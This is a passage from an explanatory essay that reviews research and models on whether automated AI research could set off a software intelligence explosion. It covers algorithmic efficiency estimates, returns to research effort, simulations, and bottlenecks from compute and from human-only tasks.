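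In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to the amount of computation developers typically used in 2017 gives a reduction of about 77 times. At 2023 levels of computation, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a reduction of 352 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found another gain that grows with scale, which comes from better dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times more computation would make the model about five times larger and the dataset about twice as large. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. The older rule wasted little computation at the model sizes OpenAI had tested,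 but more as models grew. By 2023, correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency, assuming that developers had actually followed the old rule.

The two changes that depend on scale, combined with a factor of 2.6 from improvements that work equally well at any size, give a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. Those two changes account for 88% of the doublings. For small models, trained with about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations each, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps only 20 times over the whole period. That is about 1.3 times a year, slower than the improvement in computer hardware.

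The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase made existing inventions more effective. Algorithmic efficiency would have appeared to rise every year even if nobody had invented anything new, so a steady yearly rate of improvement doesn't show that developers were inventing at a steady rate.

The measured rate also depends on which models researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large transformers with a modern "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word. These models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

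The exact figures are much less certain than the general pattern. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the largest runs used around 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to about 36,000 times. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the same two changes account for most of the progress across that range, and researchers had already found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do in modelling speech.

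### If computing power stops growing

If algorithms have improved mainly because computing power was growing, a software intelligence explosion could soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas, in which *C* now stands for AI capability, *A* for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for training computation. The usual assumption is:

*C* = *A* × *T*

Here better algorithms are always as good as more computation. Now suppose instead that algorithms can only be used to the full when there is enough computation to match them:

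*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose *T* stays at 100 while automated researchers raise *A* from 10 to 1,000. Under the usual formula, capability rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Under the alternative, it rises from 1,000 to 10,000 by the time *A* reaches 100, and further discoveries don't help until the company gets more chips. If the company then doubles its computation to 200, capability quadruples, because the added computation also lets it use more of the algorithms already discovered.

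Cunningham and colleagues chose the second formula as an extreme case, and the truth is probably between the two. But fixed computing power could also make good algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that works very well at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the method it would replace. Researchers who can run only small tests might reject an algorithm as important as the transformer.

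A good reply to this argument is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Computing power was growing fast, so they had good reason to prefer methods that would suit next year's larger machines, and little reason to get more out of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would search differently and might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent.

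Ho is sceptical that there are many large gains of this kind, because researchers would probably have found them by now. That objection is somewhat weaker if the best-funded researchers were not looking for them. A proper test would give good researchers a fixed amount of computation for a long time and measure how much progress they make, but no one has done this. We can't settle the question from past progress because developers' computing power was growing throughout.

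### Better data

Ho also notes that in the year before he wrote, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training computation. Algorithms that depend on scale don't explain this well, but better training data might.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, but Qwen3 is far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text, including large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that developers test models on.

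Millidge compared this to giving the same exam to a child who has never been to school and one whose parents have spent years preparing them for it. The second child does much better without being any more talented. He also pointed out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he believed came from big AI companies.

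Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed getting some by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of computation each time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of the newest dataset trained a program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

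With 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per model, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, and six years of better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the oldest design and data to the newest gave a total gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The ablations of Gundlach and colleagues also showed a smaller combined gain than the separate gains suggested.

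Differences in method help explain why the two experiments seem to disagree about where progress came from. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data and judged them by how well they predicted similar text, so they could not measure most of the benefit of better data. Patel and Han judged theirs by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and used models too small to show much of the benefit of designs that work best at large scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think the main value of better designs has been to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models would not show. Such runs used to break down in many ways.

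If progress comes from choosing better training text, it may not need more chips, even during an intelligence explosion. Patel and Han report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers would be well suited to this work, since they could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from filtering a fixed collection of text are limited.

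Progress would then depend on new data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help produce it, for instance by designing tasks on which models learn by trial and error. But Millidge noted the work that human experts now put into such tasks, and argued that if developers have to cover every skill by hand, progress will be slow and expensive and a sudden jump to superintelligence is unlikely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Much depends on how well models learn from text written by other models, which Patel and Han did not test.

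## When AI-run software research would speed itself up

So far, people have done most of the research behind better algorithms. If AI systems did all of it, each gain in efficiency would also enlarge the research workforce, because the same chips could run more copies of the model. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress would speed up only if the workforce grew faster than the amount of work needed for each further gain.

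Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. At first the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every further doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, each one still takes less time, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

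Now suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which take two researchers three months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled and so needs the same time.

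### The growth model

The general version of this argument, which Ord sets out step by step, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1–β</sup>

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that stands for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

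The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

If β is 0.5, the same staff achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. A company that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring for efficiency to grow at a steady rate.

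Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour depends on the company's stock of chips, *C*, and on how efficiently its software uses them:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

growth rate = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ–β</sup>

The company buys no chips, so δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> stays the same and only the last term changes. If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as efficiency rises. If λ is less than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially.

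Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t*, which is 1 + λ – β. This exponent is above 1 in exactly the same cases as the *r* defined here, but the two values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2 by the definition used here and 1.5 by Ord's.

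The model accounts for the amount of research labour but not the quality of each researcher. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend its research time on becoming smarter. Tadepalli points out that the model also implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a great one. But it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

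The equation also shows how quickly the doublings shorten or lengthen:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>λ(1/*r* – 1)</sup>

The table below applies this with λ set to 1, for a case in which the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
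| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 4.5 years |

Even when *r* is 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought guesses that this is similar to the present yearly rate of AI progress, including the contribution of new chips. So an *r* of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but not for an intelligence explosion. If automation made research much faster from the start, years of progress could happen in months even as the pace declined. If *r* is only slightly above 1, the acceleration may be too gradual to matter.

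### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet observe AI running all of its own research, so researchers estimate *r* from research done by people. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth equation implies a simple formula:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In image recognition, for example, the training efficiency of AI systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The number of researchers publishing in the field doubled roughly every 13 months, so *r* is about 1.45. It would be 2 if the true amount of research had doubled every 18 months, or 1 if every nine months.

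Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* for five kinds of software and, for comparison, the whole US economy in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Forethought drew on their results for its own estimates for AI software, first in the March 2025 paper with the toy example and then in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025).

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
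|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90% interval) |
| Erdil and colleagues | AI that learns by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 (90% interval) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 (90% interval) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 (90% interval) |
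| Erdil and colleagues | Whole US economy | 0.25 | Standard error of 0.06 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, while computing power grows | None given | About 1–4 (best guess) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, with fixed hardware | None given | About 0.5–2 (best guess) |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, with fixed hardware, once AI does all the research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (range used in simulation) |

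The chess estimate has by far the best data. It uses Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteer developers measure how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency for 255 dates between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day on proposed changes. The result is just over one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate more weight than the others and regards it as weak evidence against runaway growth.

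Stockfish also shows how far off the simple formula can be. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which would give an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. The formula works only when growth is steady, with effort growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and Stockfish was improving faster than that steady rate. If research effort didn't grow at all, progress would slow but not stop at once, and dividing by zero growth in effort would make *r* infinite.

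For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined it with broad starting assumptions about λ and β, chosen to make steady growth the typical case. The results are therefore fairly close to those from the simple formula, and almost identical for image recognition. An error as large as the one for Stockfish would lower the image recognition estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same error there, but the data aren't enough to rule it out.

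### Why counting researchers is a weak measure

For these four kinds of software, research effort means the number of people who published papers on the subject. This counts a student publishing a first paper the same as a leading researcher, and it misses changes in the average author's ability. It also depends on how the field is defined. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues counted papers a database had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. Deep learning was still a small field in 2012, so its authors multiplied quickly. A count of everyone working on computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher *r*.

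Other errors make *r* look too high. If some progress came from growing computing power, the formula wrongly attributes it to the researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses rough figures for the growth of staff and computing power at an AI company, and finds that *r* falls below 1 after adjusting for computing power.

People also move into fields that are going well, so an increase in researchers may be a result of progress as well as a cause of it. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. An absence of any effect seems very unlikely, so their failure to rule it out shows how little such data can establish.

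### From image recognition to automated AI research

Forethought's August estimate of 1.2 starts from the image recognition figure and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | A company can use more efficient training to make models more capable, which is worth more than having extra copies | 2.8 |
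| Post-training | The original figure leaves out gains from later training and from better ways of using a finished model | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | Researchers can no longer run more experiments each year | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger machines | 1.7 |
| Ideas used up beforehand | Many of the easier improvements will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

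The final figure is close to the original one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Forethought multiplied *r* by 2 to account for the value of smarter models, choosing a number between the 1.7 estimated from small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 estimated from studies of human productivity. But the adjustments for post-training and experiment compute are based mostly on judgement.

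The adjustment for fixed hardware has a firmer basis. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, but over a period when researchers were moving to ever larger machines. OpenAI measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplied *r* by 9/16.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues, a 3,360-fold gain overall but only about 20-fold for small models, suggest that this cut should be larger. The smaller gain amounts to 37% as many doublings as the larger one. Using 37% in place of 9/16 (56%) would lower *r* to 1.1, and the last adjustment would then lower it to about 0.8. Those small models were far smaller than anything an AI company would use, and automated researchers might find algorithms better suited to fixed hardware, so 0.8 isn't a better estimate than 1.2. But one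 reasonable change to one adjustment is enough to move *r* from above 1 to below it.

Forethought also estimated *r* by counting only the gains that let a company run more copies of a model, which avoids having to put an uncertain value on smarter models. This estimate was between about 1 and 2, before any reduction for fixed hardware.

### Forethought's simulation

The August paper also uses a simulation to estimate how much progress would follow. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

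The growth equation is the one above with two additions. Progress depends on experiment compute as well as on labour, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. Forethought ran the simulation many times, choosing the four main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
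| *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. A simple economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up. Five AI researchers surveyed gave average answers equivalent to 10-fold when they estimated the total directly and 28-fold when they estimated each source separately. Forethought chose a lower central estimate of 8-fold, partly because less capable AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

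The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. Forethought uses the same method as in its estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude. It adds the gap between AI and human learning, here 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, to the possible gains beyond human learning, here 4 to 10. The second range comes from multiplying guesses about separate weaknesses of the brain. For instance, people don't live long enough to learn from as much data as their brains could use, and Forethought guesses that fixing this alone might yield a 10- to 100,000-fold gain.

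At least three years of AI progress took place within one year in 57% of the runs, and within four months in 41%. Ten years of progress took place within one year in 18% of the runs. Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than now, but not 30 times faster unless AI systems discover a fundamentally new approach.

These results compare software progress during the explosion with recent progress from software and chips together. Forethought assumes that software produced half of recent progress, so for software alone to deliver three years of AI progress in one year, it must improve six times as fast as it has recently. The middle value for the initial speed-up, 8 times, would be more than enough if it lasted a year.

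Acceleration adds little in the middle case. With an *r* of 1.2 and the middle value for the effect of extra labour, each doubling of software takes 97% as long as the last. At that rate, software would have to double 20 times, a gain of about a million times, before the pace of progress doubled. But *r* falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and progress then starts to slow. Most of the compression therefore comes from the jump in pace at the start, and *r* mainly affects how long that jump lasts. If *r* were 0.7, the same eightfold jump would fade so quickly that the first year would produce less than two years of AI progress.

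The simulation's probabilities also follow closely from the ranges that Forethought chose. The simulation gives a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump, which is just the share of its range for *r* that lies above 1. Forethought set that range to run from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2. Similarly, about 60% of the range for the initial speed-up lies above the sixfold pace needed for three years of progress in one. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation is most useful for working out what a given set of assumptions implies, and it provides little independent evidence that an explosion will happen.

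One variant of the simulation starts earlier, with AI speeding up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32%. Forethought thinks this rise occurs because the variant begins with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

### Thorstad's objection

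The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024) that diminishing returns are a strong reason to doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Because sustained accelerating growth would be extraordinary, he thinks those who predict it need much better evidence than they have provided.

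The growth model already accounts for diminishing returns through β. Ideas can become much harder to find while *r* remains above 1, as Thorstad's own example shows. Over about four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. By the simple formula, that makes *r* about 5. Forethought's March paper gives similar figures, about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Forethought warns that these may be too high. Even if the formula overstates *r* for chips as much as it did for Stockfish, *r* would still be above 1.

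Linear gains per doubling wouldn't prevent an explosion either, though they would make it less dramatic. In the conversion that Erdil and colleagues used, a gain of about 100 rating points equals one doubling of Stockfish's efficiency. If efficiency doubles every year, the rating rises by about 100 points a year, so exponential growth in efficiency looks like slow progress. But if each doubling takes less time than the last, the rating also rises faster and faster.

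Other evidence supports Thorstad. For the economy as a whole, *r* is far below 1, so if AI research came to resemble the average field, full automation would give only a temporary boost. The estimate for chess, the best-measured kind of software, is also slightly below 1. Of the five estimates for software, only the one for programs that solve logic problems has a range entirely above 1, and that estimate rests on a single average growth rate and a count of authors. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with a software-driven singularity but aren't strong evidence for one. So Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the acceleration would happen. But the estimates don't show that diminishing returns would prevent it either, because *r* could easily be on either side of 1.

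If *r* is below 1, the software loop can't sustain acceleration on its own, but it might in combination with other loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

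## Human-only tasks and scarce computing power as limits

An *r* above 1 leads to acceleration only if AI labour is all that research needs. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and people still do the tasks that AI can't. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow very quickly while the number of chips and people stayed the same. The effect of the extra labour depends on how well it can substitute for more chips and people.

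### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Cars and drivers are complements, so a taxi firm with ten drivers gains nothing by buying a thousand cars.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, extra cars are useless without extra drivers. A common formula for research output *R*, with *L* for labour and *E* for experiment compute, is:

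*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 – 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. Suppose labour, experiment compute and output all start at 1, and AI labour then grows a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | No ceiling |
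| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on research output, however many researchers there are. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows once output reaches the ceiling. But if the ceiling is high, an intelligence explosion could happen before then.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Human researchers are the other fixed input. AI research involves many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting a result, and AI can do only some of them. Tadepalli models research as a set of complementary tasks. He defines a "software intelligence explosion" as self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, so a burst of progress that later fades would not count.

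In his model, AI becomes more capable, so it can do a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient, so a fixed number of chips supplies more AI labour. The table below applies his formula, with his central value of 0.61 for σ, and gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

| AI labour compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
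|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output from 2 to 5.5, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing, because people still have to do the other half. Automating more tasks without adding AI labour doesn't help either, as the top row shows, because AI spreads the same labour over more tasks.

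Both kinds of progress therefore have to be fast enough, and the slower one decides whether research keeps accelerating. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the AI labour that the chips supply must more than double, and so must the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. In symbols:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

task returns = λμ/((1 – σ)β) > 1

As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. When the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%, a given number of chips supplies η% (eta) more AI labour, and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ% (mu). The efficiency returns are the *r* of the simpler growth model, applied to the computing power needed to run AI rather than to train it. The task returns also depend on σ, because human-only tasks hold research back less when other tasks can partly make up for them.

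The share of human-only tasks never reaches zero in this model. Research can keep accelerating anyway, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

### Time horizons as a stand-in for automation

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so it is hard to measure how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

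He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, using the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks and weighting each task by that time. Once the time horizon passes four hours, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. If people do 10% of the work now, they do 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two.

The leading systems' time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing in a software explosion. He compares the software part with the growth in research staff at leading companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. This gives task returns of 3.45, far above the required 1.

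This figure is based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work. The task returns would fall to about 1.4, which would still be enough.

A bigger problem is that task length may be a poor measure of what AI can't do. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a research direction that will produce results in a year. AI may remain unable to do this even after it can do coding tasks that take a person months. A few such tasks would be enough to hold research back, because the share of work that only humans can do would stop shrinking.

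### Why efficiency decides the result

The efficiency returns are only 1.07, because research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year and Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions. He divides the rest equally among two estimates based on training compute and one of the gains that don't depend on scale. The estimate based on running costs would alone give returns of about 1.4, while the one based on gains that don't depend on scale would give only about 0.1.

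To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the task condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither condition met | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, so the 49% is how often those estimates, combined in his model, meet both conditions. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The estimates are noisy, mostly describe past AI development, and cover different periods. For example, his data on staff begin in late 2022 and his data on running costs in April 2024.

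The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could make an explosion less likely. It leaves out the full automation of research too, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient at that task. Full automation or superhuman judgement could make an explosion more likely.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty because the efficiency returns are so close to 1 and the published rates differ widely. In the central case, a drop of about 6% in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion, whereas the task returns could fall by two-thirds and still be high enough. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24%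 of the uncertainty, about half as much as knowing the rate of efficiency progress.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure what Tadepalli's model leaves out. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes estimates of its staff numbers, average pay, research compute and the price of renting chips.

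Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded. If compute and researchers are substitutes, a company should buy enough extra compute to outweigh the fall in price, so compute's share of its budget should grow. If they are complements, extra compute is of little use without extra researchers, so compute's share should shrink.

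Their baseline equation is:

ln(*E*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *E*/*L* is research compute per employee, *w* is average pay and *p* is the price of computation. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. An explosion would then require only the usual condition, that *r* is above 1.

They also estimated σ on the assumption that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest training runs. The relevant price is then the price of such an experiment, which rose because the largest runs grew faster than computation got cheaper. The resulting estimate is –0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

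The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, depending on whether research inputs are measured in computation or in full-size experiments. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper, pay stays the same, and a company buys 30 times as much research compute per employee. This strong response to the lower price implies that σ is about 1.5. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company can run only 0.3 times as many per employee. The number of experiments has fallen by a much smaller factor than their price has risen, which implies that σ is about 0.5.

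Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress on fixed hardware would keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They think this is implausible, because it would mean that even a human staff of constant size would make faster and faster progress.

The data are insufficient to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption most weakens the results for the version with full-size experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments a company could run never changed.

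The baseline estimate is also doubtful. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. In one of the paper's checks, calculating the price of computation differently lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say they have not found overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

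### What scarce compute does to *r*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a middle assumption in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, setting σ at 1. Extra labour then always helps, but fixed compute reduces how much. They estimated that compute makes up about two-thirds of what an AI company spends on research, and took this as its share of the contribution to research. In simplified form:

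*R* = *E*<sup>2/3</sup> × *L*<sup>1/3</sup>

If *E* is fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 4.6 times. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour, but research output rises by only a third of a doubling (about 26%), instead of the full doubling it would show if labour were the only input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide *r* by three. This lowers their central estimates from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models and from 1.26 to about 0.4 for image recognition. Even the top of their range for language models, 3.2, falls to just above 1.

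The two-thirds figure is rough. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Under broader definitions of research spending, the share is around 75%. More importantly, a budget reflects what an extra dollar of compute or labour is worth now, when companies are short of both. If AI labour became a thousand times more plentiful, labour's contribution would stay at a third only if σ were exactly 1. It would shrink towards zero if compute and labour were complements (σ below 1) and grow if they were substitutes (σ above 1).

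Ho and Whitfill think that better statistics on past progress won't resolve this, and propose experiments:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make.
- Check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Measure how much software progress comes from better data.

Randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute would be the most direct test of whether people can find good algorithms with little of it. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets provides some evidence about the effect of data, though only for small models. Testing methods at the largest scale requires about as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could do it.

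In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed experiments with randomised budgets among the evidence they wanted, and suggested cheaper alternatives. A company could run the experiment with AI researchers instead of human ones, or just ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from the same chips

Epoch AI had earlier pointed out that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ were the same in AI research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gave several reasons to think AI research is different. Studies of factories usually cover periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI labour could grow by many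 orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

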